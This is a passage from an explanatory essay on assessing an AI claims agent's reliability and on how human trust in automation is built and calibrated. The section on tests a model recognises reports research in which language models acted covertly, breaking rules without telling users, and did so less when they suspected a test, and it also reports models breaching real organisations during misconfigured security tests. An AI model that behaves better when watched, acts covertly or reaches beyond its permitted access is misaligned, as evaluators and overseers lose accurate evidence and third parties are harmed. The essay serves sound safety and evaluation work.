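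If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never fail in one of the two ways, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference until the first failure occurs. When the failure types are lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the analysis for every combination of types and using the lowest result. With two errors, the insurer would repeat it for two wrongful refusals, two wrongful payments, and one of each.

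The type is easier to record at the time, although that sometimes takes judgement. After a car brakes, analysts have to work out whether it would otherwise have hit something. If the agent recommends an investigation and the claimant gives up, the insurer may never find out whether the claim was valid.

### Failures that come in clusters

Software failures can cluster for reasons other than similar claims arriving together, which casts further doubt on whether results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe two such reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. One failure can corrupt the program's stored data and cause another, and conditions can get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

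An agent with a given failure rate is more likely to have a perfect record if its failures cluster. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of claims. If its failures are independent, it has about a 0.004% chance of handling 1,000 claims without a failure. If they come in unbroken runs of 100, with an average of one run per 10,000 claims, the overall rate is still 1%, but the chance of a perfect record over 1,000 claims is about 90%.

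Salako and Zhao let an assessor include doubt about independence in the calculation. They find that if the assessor's initial confidence in the system is too low, a growing record of success will eventually reduce that confidence. We would expect a long perfect record from a reliable system, but also from an unreliable one that has so far met only easy conditions. In some cases, a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than a perfect one, perhaps because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

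Salako and Muhammad find a similar reversal for their monitor. Unless the assessor is certain the results are independent, the guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. The smaller the doubt, the longer the simple calculation remains a good approximation. Salako and Zhao also find cases where assuming independence does no harm, so an assessor should check how much the assumption affects the result before discarding the record.

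### Tests that a model recognises

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They put models in artificial situations that gave them a reason to act covertly, such as by breaking a rule without telling the user, and examined what the models did and the reasoning they wrote beforehand.

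In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that recognising this made covert actions less common. Training the models against covert actions sharply reduced such actions, but the trained models also more often mentioned being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

These results show that a model can behave better in tests than it would in the same situations outside them. They do not show how often models act covertly in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke such behaviour. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to whether it has recognised a test, so an evaluator can't correct the score just by counting how often the reasoning mentions one.

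The insurer can reduce the problem by running its trial on real incoming claims in their usual format, instead of invented ones with unrealistically tidy details. After release, handlers can check a random sample of the agent's work, and the insurer can compare the error rate in that sample with the rate in the trial.

Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. An insurer that assumes its agent cannot reach the bank during a trial should check this.

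### Widening use in stages

Only real use can settle some of these doubts. Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that developers have to deploy a self-driving car on a large scale to resolve the uncertainty about its safety, but that this uncertainty is a reason not to deploy it.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. It suggests that a regulator initially needs enough confidence for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the aircraft's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

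Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this idea into a calculation. The assessor starts with some confidence P that the system will never cause a particular kind of mishap. Suppose it has completed m trials safely, and the next stage would be k times as long. If the system is faulty, let x be its chance of completing the first m trials without a mishap. The probability that the next stage will also be safe is then

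[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so the conservative assessor uses the value that makes this probability lowest.

The insurer could apply this to the conventional program that checks its payments. Suppose it is 80% confident that the program will never release money to the wrong account, and it accepts up to a 10% chance of such a mistake in the next stage. It starts with 1,000 payments, which all reach the right people, and considers releasing 3,000 more, so k is 3. The probability is lowest when x is about 0.61:

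(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61⁴) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61) ≈ 0.90

The insurer can therefore go ahead with the 3,000 payments. If they are all correct, its record grows to 4,000, and the next stage can include up to 12,000. If its 80% confidence was justified, the chance of any mistake across all future stages is at most 20%.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence an assessor needs for stages of different lengths:

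| Length of the next stage | For 90% confidence in a safe stage | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the record | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Same as the record | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times the record | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times the record | 86% | 93% | 99% |

The record of past operation provides much of the confidence needed for a short stage of future operation. It adds little when the stage is ten times as long as the record, so the assessor must be nearly as confident before considering the record as they want to be afterwards.

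A stage also takes less calendar time when use is growing. If a fleet adds the same number of vehicles every month, its total mileage grows with the square of time. With k at 3, the fleet can reach a total of four times its past mileage, which it will do when it has operated for twice as long. One safe year then supports only one more year, compared with three for a fleet of constant size.

The claims agent is a harder case than the payment program, because nobody can be 80% confident that a language model will never refuse a valid claim. Bishop and colleagues let the assessor treat a very low failure rate as zero for short stages. If the insurer is 80% confident that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 10,000 valid claims, ignoring that rate over 100 claims adds at most about 1% to the risk. The approximation fails over 10,000 claims, because an agent with a rate just under 1 in 10,000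 would probably make at least one wrongful refusal.

Introducing the system in stages exposes fewer people to the early risk, but the first claimants still face it, so the insurer should give them a quick way to have a handler review the decision.

### When permission should end

In Bishop and colleagues' calculation, a single mishap removes all confidence, because it proves that the system can fail. They consider this reasonable early on, when a mishap should be extremely unlikely. If the payment program sends money to a fraudster's account, the insurer should stop automatic payments and go back to checking each one.

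Repairing the program does not restore the old permission, because the repaired program is a new version and the repair may have introduced another fault. For systems that use machine learning, Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs might make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement. After very long operation, even an acceptable system will have had some mishaps, and the insurer can then judge it by its failure rate.

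An update should reset permission for everything it could have affected. A new language model resets the agent's record on refusals, although the insurer can carry over part of that record if it has enough evidence that the new version is no worse. The new model does not affect the proof that the payment program blocks payments above 5,000 pounds. Adding cover for home batteries resets permission for battery claims, which should go to handlers until the agent has built a record on them.

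To apply these rules, the insurer has to notice changes and failures after release. As in the trial, it should record the model version and the agent's instructions. For each claim, it should also log the type of claim, the final decision and the type of any error discovered. Safety researchers call successful complaints a lagging indicator because they show harm that has already happened. The insurer can get an earlier warning from leading indicators, such as a rise in recommendations that handlers overrule or in claims that fit none of the usual categories.

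The insurer can also have handlers review 100 randomly chosen files each week, including refusals that nobody has complained about. Suppose the agent normally makes errors on 1% of claims, and the insurer suspends the agent's permission whenever a week's sample contains four or more errors. About 2% of weeks will produce a false alarm. If an unannounced update raises the error rate to 5%, the check has a 74% chance of catching it in the first week and a 98% chance within three weeks.

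## How do people come to trust a machine by using it?

A claims handler who works with the insurer's agent sees its recommendations every day and remembers some mistakes better than others. She uses this experience, rather than a calculated upper bound on the agent's failure rate, to decide over time how closely to check its work. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how people come to trust machines, mostly by having volunteers supervise simulated factories and vehicles. Companies that sell AI agents can now also study this in records of real work.

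### Trust before any experience

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, as summarised by Abbass and colleagues, reviewed the experiments on trust in automation and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the person's own state. Learned trust comes from what the person knew about the system beforehand and what they learn by using it.

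People who tend to trust machines can still supervise them carefully. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's complacency about automation with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but they present this only as a possibility to investigate. The insurer should not assume that its most sceptical handlers will catch the most errors.

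Shawn Tseng and B. J. Fogg, in a 1999 article on the credibility of computers, distinguished four kinds of credibility by where they come from:

| Kind | Where it comes from | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed | General assumptions | "Computers don't have favourites" |
| Reputed | What other people report | Another branch says the agent is excellent |
| Surface | Appearance and manner | It writes in tidy, confident paragraphs |
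| Experienced | First-hand use over time | It has been right about the last thirty leaks |

A new handler can judge a machine only by its presumed, reputed and surface credibility. Experiments that Lee and See review suggest that each can affect her behaviour, although none makes the machine more accurate. Pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on an automated system more than students did. In another experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to people with dominant personalities, while submissive people preferred more tentative advice.

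In the Beta calculation, early impressions like these act as the imaginary results a person starts with, and a few hundred real results would outweigh them. But a handler may decide in her first week whether to keep opening the files. If she stops because of the agent's reputation, she will have few real results to learn from.

### Performance, process and purpose

The engineering psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed one of the first detailed accounts of what people expect from a machine they trust. As Abbass and colleagues report, Muir combined ideas from the sociologist Bernard Barber with research on trust in close relationships, and wrote trust as a sum of expectations:

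trust = expected persistence + expected competence + expected responsibility

Persistence means that the world, including the machine, will keep working as it has so far. Competence means that the machine can do the task. Responsibility matters most when the user cannot judge competence and must rely on the other party to put her interests first. The plus signs are best read loosely, because an agent that refuses every claim is perfectly persistent but useless.

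Lee and See group the grounds for trust differently, into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has worked. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. A handler may trust the claims agent because it has been right about leaks (performance), because it checks the policy before the photographs (process), or because she believes the insurer wants fair decisions, not just fewer payments (purpose).

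People also infer one ground for trust from another. If the agent keeps giving good answers, the handler may conclude that its method is sound. Lee and See report that trust based on several grounds tends to be more stable than trust based on one. A handler who relies on performance alone may lose confidence after a bad week. A handler who also understands why the agent struggles with storm damage can keep trusting it with thefts. Process is a risky ground for trusting a language model, however, because the reasons it writes may not be what determined its recommendation.

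In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray found that faith that a machine would cope with situations the user had not yet seen was important early on. Dependability (a judgement about the machine's general character) and predictability followed. Muir had expected trust to develop as it does between people, starting with predictability, moving on to dependability and ending in faith. Lee and See explain that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose, which gave them grounds for faith before they had seen it work.

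In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. The order is therefore doubtful and probably depends on what people learn first. A handler who starts with the sales brochure and one who starts with a month of corrected files could reach the same level of trust for different reasons.

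### Experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of the early evidence on how trust changes comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments that used it. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers, some of which developed faults. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

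In the first experiment, a fault affected operators' trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation in which an operator's present trust depends on their previous trust, the plant's performance and whether a fault has occurred. An operator may therefore still be wary of a controller that is working normally again after a fault.

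In the second experiment, trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much the operators used the controllers. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results and linked the individual biases to the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so some of the variance reflects disposition rather than what they learned in the plant.

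Self-confidence makes it harder to infer trust from behaviour. An expert handler may trust the agent a good deal but trust herself more, and so decide the claim herself. A trainee may trust the agent less than she does but still follow it, because he trusts his own judgement even less. If handlers get less practice once they start using the agent, their self-confidence may fall, and they may rely on the agent more without trusting it any more.

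Trust also affected how often people checked the automation. In two experiments with a simulated process, Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less. Operators in Lee's fourth experiment also monitored untrusted automation more often. Checking trusted automation less is a sensible use of limited attention, but it can make trust hard to correct. Suppose a handler opens every file at first, finds few mistakes and then opens only one file in ten. She will now find about a tenth as many mistakes, and may conclude that the agent has improved.

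### One failure after ten successes

People who start out trusting a machine can also come to trust it too little. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Abbass and colleagues, people with no experience of an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, and some relied on it when their own judgement was better. After using it, people trusted it less, even when it performed better than they did. They no longer underused the aid when they were given continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own, which suggests they had been judging its mistakes more harshly than their own.

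The size of the drop in trust after a failure is weak evidence that failures affect trust more than successes do, although many researchers draw that conclusion from results of this kind. Suppose a handler starts with a uniform prior and sees ten acceptable recommendations in a row. Her expected success rate is then 11/12, or about 0.92. Another success would raise it to 12/13, an increase of less than 0.01, while a failure would lower it to 11/13, or about 0.85. The drop is eleven times as large as the increase, even though the calculation gives both results the same weight, because she already expects success and learns little from another one.

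To find out whether people really give failures extra weight, researchers need a model that separates the weight of a result from the surprise it causes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, do this by extending the Beta calculation. They represent a person's trust with two running totals, α for successes and β for failures:

after a success, α increases by wˢ

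after a failure, β increases by wᶠ

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each person has their own weights and starting totals. If the handler starts with totals of 1 and 1, gives each success a weight of 1 and gives each failure a weight of 3, then one failure after ten successes reduces her trust to

11 / (11 + 1 + 3) = 11/15 ≈ 0.73

With equal weights it would be 0.85. She now needs 33 more successes in a row to get back to 0.92, compared with 11 if the weights had been equal.

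Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images. Participants could see only one task at a time, so they needed an automatic threat detector, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Each participant completed 100 trials and rated their trust after every one.

The fitted weight was generally larger for failures than for successes. This is better evidence than the size of a drop in trust, because the model already accounts for surprise. Participants' starting totals also tended to favour success, which fits the finding that people are often somewhat optimistic about a new aid.

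Even so, failures do not always count for more than successes. In Guo and Yang's model, the effect of a result also depends on how much the person already trusts the machine. Suppose the handler's totals add up to 12 and she still gives failures triple weight. If her trust is below about 0.28, a success will raise it by more than a failure would lower it. Lee and See also cite several studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while other people's changed relatively little. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that people's trust in a table-clearing robot rose gradually as they saw it succeed and fell when they saw it fail. This confirms the direction of the changes but does not show that people gave failures extra weight.

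Nor is extra weight necessarily a mistake. If a machine succeeds on a proportion r of tasks, trust in the model eventually settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

If a person gives failures triple weight, her trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. This underestimates the success rate, and more experience will not correct it. But the extra weight can make her estimate more accurate when some failures go unnoticed. Suppose 4% of the claims agent's recommendations are wrong and the handler finds out about only a quarter of these, so she sees a success rate of 99%. Her trust settles at 0.99 with equal weights and at 0.97 with triple weight on failures, which is closer to the true 96%. A person may also give failures more weight because one wrongful refusal can do more harm than one correct recommendation does good.

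### How well the model predicts trust

Guo and Yang tested their model by predicting each participant's ratings from the other 38 participants' data and the participant's own ratings in the first ten trials and every tenth trial afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error (root mean square) was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for Optimo. Optimo normally also uses data on the user's behaviour, but Guo and Yang removed this so that all three models used the same kind of information. This makes the comparison fairer but less informative about how Optimo would perform with its full data.

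The predictions also depended on regular correction from participants' ratings. When the model received these ratings only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. An insurer that wanted to predict handlers' trust in the agent from its results would still have to ask them occasionally how much they trusted it.

Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" changed roughly as the model predicted, that of "oscillators" rose and fell much more, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. Four participants almost always gave such low ratings. Because the sorting used the size of the model's prediction error, "oscillator" partly means someone whose trust the model predicts badly. Oscillators may be a stable personality type, but 100 trials in about an hour are too few to show that.

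The model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant and that the person learns immediately whether it succeeded. With claims, however, a wrongful refusal may look like a success for weeks until the claimant complains. With fixed weights, the order of results also doesn't affect the final figure, so ten successes and one failure give 11/15 whether the failure comes first or last. But order might matter to a handler whose first claim went badly, and Lee's finding that a fault affects trust over several trials suggests that timing does matter.

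### How experienced users supervise AI agents

Records from coding agents show what people do over hundreds of sessions, far longer than most experiments last. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users must approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. They can switch to full auto-approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

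People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching it work and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each step.

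This differs from the pasteurisation plant, where operators monitored automation less as they trusted it more. The two findings are compatible if new users of Claude Code rarely interrupt because they already have the agent stop at every step. Interruptions are also a poor measure of attention. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. A user can interrupt for some of these reasons without having checked the work.

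The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading of the same figures, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The difference could be even smaller per action if experienced users have longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that agents took about 5 actions per prompt from novices at the task and about 12 per prompt from experts. If new and experienced users of the product differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions for new users to 0.75 for experienced ones. This is only an illustration, because expertise in a task is not the same as experience with the product, but it shows that interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall.

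Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a Stanford team's analysis of a broader group of users, based on conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. Over half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The results suggest that people often stay involved when the stakes are high, but they don't show that people notice Claude's mistakes.

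Coding is also unusually easy to supervise, because programmers can run the code and its tests. Anthropic notes that the same shift may be slower, or take a different form, where checking the work needs as much expertise as doing it. For example, a handler may have to read the whole file to check whether a refusal is right.

### Other reasons why approvals rise

Suppose the insurer finds that handlers accepted 80% of the agent's recommendations without opening the file in June, compared with 40% in January. Their trust may have grown, but the insurer would need more detailed records to rule out other explanations:

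| Explanation | What the insurer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Handlers trust the agent more | The same handlers give it higher trust ratings and check comparable claims less, even when they are rested |
| Handlers are tired | They check less late in the day or when the queue is long, and more after a break |
| Claims are easier | The change disappears when the insurer compares claims of the same type and difficulty |
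| The model is better | The new version makes fewer errors on old files, and checking drops after the update |
| Dissatisfied handlers have left | The average changes, but the handlers who stayed behave as they did in January |

Several of these can be true at once, and a better model is also a good reason for trust to rise. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, but the agent also needed less help. Among all users, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic argues that better models cannot be the only cause. But users may take weeks to discover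 what a new model can do, which would also produce a smooth increase.

Easier tasks are a less likely explanation for Claude Code as a whole. In Anthropic's later analysis, the estimated value of the average session, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. However, more valuable work is not always harder to supervise, and these figures combine all users, so they don't show how individuals' work changed as they gained experience.

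The average rate of auto-approval could rise substantially just because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose half of all new users auto-approve 40% of their sessions and the other half never use auto-approval, so the average is 20%. If everyone in the cautious half quits before reaching 750 sessions, the average among the rest is 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. This is an extreme case, but everyone with 750 sessions stayed. They were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions required an average of about five a day.

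Some evidence suggests that people with bad experiences are more likely to give up. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. If novices who abandon sessions also tend to leave the product, long-standing users will include fewer people whose early attempts failed. To separate this effect from growing trust, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session, including those who quit.

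Fatigue is harder to detect, and Anthropic's figures do not measure it. A programmer who has approved two hundred harmless commands may turn on auto-approval because she trusts the agent or because she is tired of clicking. After that there are no approvals to time, so the records can't show whether she was reading the commands or just pressing the button. The insurer may still be able to detect fatigue in its handlers if it keeps manual approval during the trial and records how long each handler has the file open.

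## How can trust be matched to what the system can do?

A handler who opens fewer files than she used to may have learned which claims the agent handles well, or she may have stopped checking. The insurer can tell which only by comparing her trust with what the agent can do.

### Misuse and disuse

Trusting a system beyond what it can do (over-trust) tends to lead to misuse, and trusting it less than its capabilities warrant (under-trust) tends to lead to disuse. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for any overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Overreliance can lead people to stop monitoring the automation properly. Lee and See give an example of each problem. When the automatic navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before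 running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly starts with false alarms, often because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the problem is. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent, and an alarm flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it will flag 90 fraudulent ones and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. A claims handler who learns to ignore the alarm has good reason to, but she will also miss the 90 frauds it flags.

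They also describe "abuse", which is automating part of a job without enough thought for how well people can do the rest. If an insurer installs an agent and then gives each handler three times as many files, the handlers will have no time to check the files, and training them to be sceptical won't fix that.

### Resolution and specificity

A person's trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide to individual decisions. Lee and See therefore distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity.

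Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a handler rates her trust in an old agent at 85 out of 100 and in its replacement at 90. The old agent was right on 70% of claims, and the new one is right on 98%. Her trust rose by only 5 points when accuracy rose by 28, so its resolution is low.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or time. In the insurer's weighted trial, the agent was right on 98% of leaks, 99% of thefts and 88% of storm claims, or 97.3% overall. A handler who trusts it at 97% on every claim is almost perfectly calibrated overall, but her trust lacks functional specificity because it is nine points too high on storm claims. It would also lack temporal specificity if it stayed at 97% during the week after a faulty update, when the agent was misreading a clause.

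An insurer that asks its handlers one question about "the agent" cannot detect either problem. It would have to ask about storm claims separately, and ask again after an update.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose the agent reviews 100 claims and recommends either paying or refusing each one. It is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Three handlers each review all 100 recommendations, and a handler who rejects one makes the opposite decision.

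| | Anna | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Recommendations accepted in total | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Right decisions in the end | 92 | 68 | 80 |

Anna and Beth both accept 80% of the agent's recommendations, and the agent is right 80% of the time. If a questionnaire asked how far they trusted it, both might answer 80%. But Beth accepts 80% of the correct recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, which is no better than accepting 80% at random. She makes fewer right decisions than Carol, who over-trusts the agent and accepts everything.

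*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output and underreliance as rejecting correct output. By these definitions, Beth overrelies 16 times and underrelies 16 times. The two cancel out in the acceptance rate, so the insurer needs to report both counts.

These counts also have limits. If an agent is right 98% of the time and a handler has no way to check it, accepting everything is sensible, even though each wrong recommendation she accepts counts as overreliance. Accepting a recommendation also doesn't always show reliance, because she might have reached the same decision alone. Researchers can test for reliance by having people answer before they see any advice, then counting how often they change their answers.

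A handler's judgement is also harder to measure when the agent is good. If the agent fails on 2% of claims, she sees only about two wrong recommendations in 100, too few to assess how well she catches them. The insurer would need about 1,000 decisions to see 20 errors, and it would have to know the right answer to every claim.

### Learning whether the advice was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions before receiving AI advice. In the first three, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant or, in some conditions, received only a one-line hint. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. This let them give it a perfect or very poor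 record over the first four questions, then see whether students followed it on the fifth.

The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to the different conditions. The last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations, these shares gave up their correct answer:

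| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students told the right answer each time | Students told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students learned to rely on the good assistant more than the bad one only if they found out the right answers. Among students who got no feedback, the ten-point difference in favour of the bad assistant could easily be due to chance.

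The feedback taught the students how reliable the assistant was overall, but it did not help them spot when it was wrong. Of those who had correctly learned that an assistant was reliable, two-thirds gave up a right answer they had been about 95% sure of when the assistant disagreed. A claims handler who has received a month of good advice about leaks could make the same mistake the first time the agent misjudges a roof.

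The students could, to some extent, tell good arguments from bad ones. On the first question in the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. The advantage of arguing for the truth disappeared on questions where students had little confidence in their own answer, which are the questions on which people most need advice.

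The second experiment also shows that questionnaires and behaviour can disagree. Students got no feedback, and on the final question they followed the always-right assistant 90% of the time and the always-wrong one 89% of the time. Yet when they later rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a seven-point scale, they gave the always-right one 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. They seem to have noticed something without acting on it. An insurer that used only the questionnaire would conclude that its handlers could tell a good agent from a bad one, even if they followed both equally often.

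These assistants were more extreme than a normal product, since few products are wrong every time and most are not instructed to mislead. The interaction also lasted only five short conversations. But the students who got feedback had it easier than a claims handler in one respect, because their feedback was immediate and unambiguous, while a handler's often comes late or not at all.

The insurer could supply the missing feedback itself by putting a few long-settled files in each handler's queue, with the agent's recommendation attached, and telling her the settled answer as soon as she decides. If it included some files that the agent gets wrong, it would also learn how often she catches mistakes, without harming any claimant. It should not include too many of those files, or handlers will think the agent is worse than it is.

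### What a model knows and what its users think

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how poorly they do this by comparing two kinds of confidence in the same answers. Model confidence was the probability the model assigned internally to its answer being right, which users normally don't see. Human confidence was the probability a participant assigned to the answer being right after reading the model's explanation.

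They used two measures. The first groups answers by stated confidence and checks each group against its actual accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total number. The other measure is the AUC, which the Michigan researchers used to test the sepsis model. Here it measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If Beth said "80%" for all 100 of her claims, they would form one group with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8. Her calibration error would be zero, but her AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, because her scores would be the same for right and wrong claims.

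Participants read explanations from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions, and from GPT-4o on trivia:

| AUC | Model's confidence | Human confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models contained useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but readers received very little of it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

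Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but this finding is weaker than the AUC result. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the two models answering multiple-choice questions were right only about half the time, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how people rank the answers.

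Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may partly explain this, because developers train models on human preferences and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. A model may also write whatever best supports the answer it has already given.

In a further experiment, each explanation opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. Participants saw these cases mixed with many where the wording did not match, so the analysis only simulated a model that reliably reports its uncertainty. The study can't show how people would treat such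 a model after a month of use.

The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most lacked the knowledge to do better. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A message that the model is uncertain is more useful to an experienced claims handler, who can open the file and work out the answer. If a trainee sees the same message, the insurer should send the claim to someone else.

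### Confidence scores, explanations and prompts to think

A number can express confidence more precisely than words. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Tschandl and colleagues in which confidence scores made AI-assisted medical diagnosis more accurate. It also cites the finding that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so their high-confidence predictions can be wrong. If the agent is right on 88% of storm claims, displaying "95%" beside one would lead a handler to trust it too much. The insurer should therefore check the scores separately for each type of claim before showing them to anyone.

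Explanations are a more doubtful remedy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that explanations help more when they show where and why the AI might fail. For example, a handler who reads "The photograph does not show the underside of the roof" knows what to look for, while three paragraphs of reasoning may only make the refusal seem well considered.

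Other designs try to interrupt people's habit of accepting AI answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a test of three such designs with 400 people, who answered questions on logic or estimated quantities from images. The designs were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that were implied but not stated. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

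Overreliance can fall without any benefit, so a study that measures only overreliance can make a harmful disclaimer look successful. Suppose that, in the table of 100 decisions, a disclaimer makes Carol uneasy and she rejects ten recommendations at random. On average, eight of these will be correct and two wrong. She now overrelies 18 times instead of 20, but her right decisions fall from 80 to 74.

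Prompts that make people think before they accept a recommendation, known as cognitive forcing functions, have a better record. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such prompts reduced overreliance. The insurer might make a handler record her own decision before the agent's recommendation appears. But if she has to review every file properly first, the agent saves her no time.

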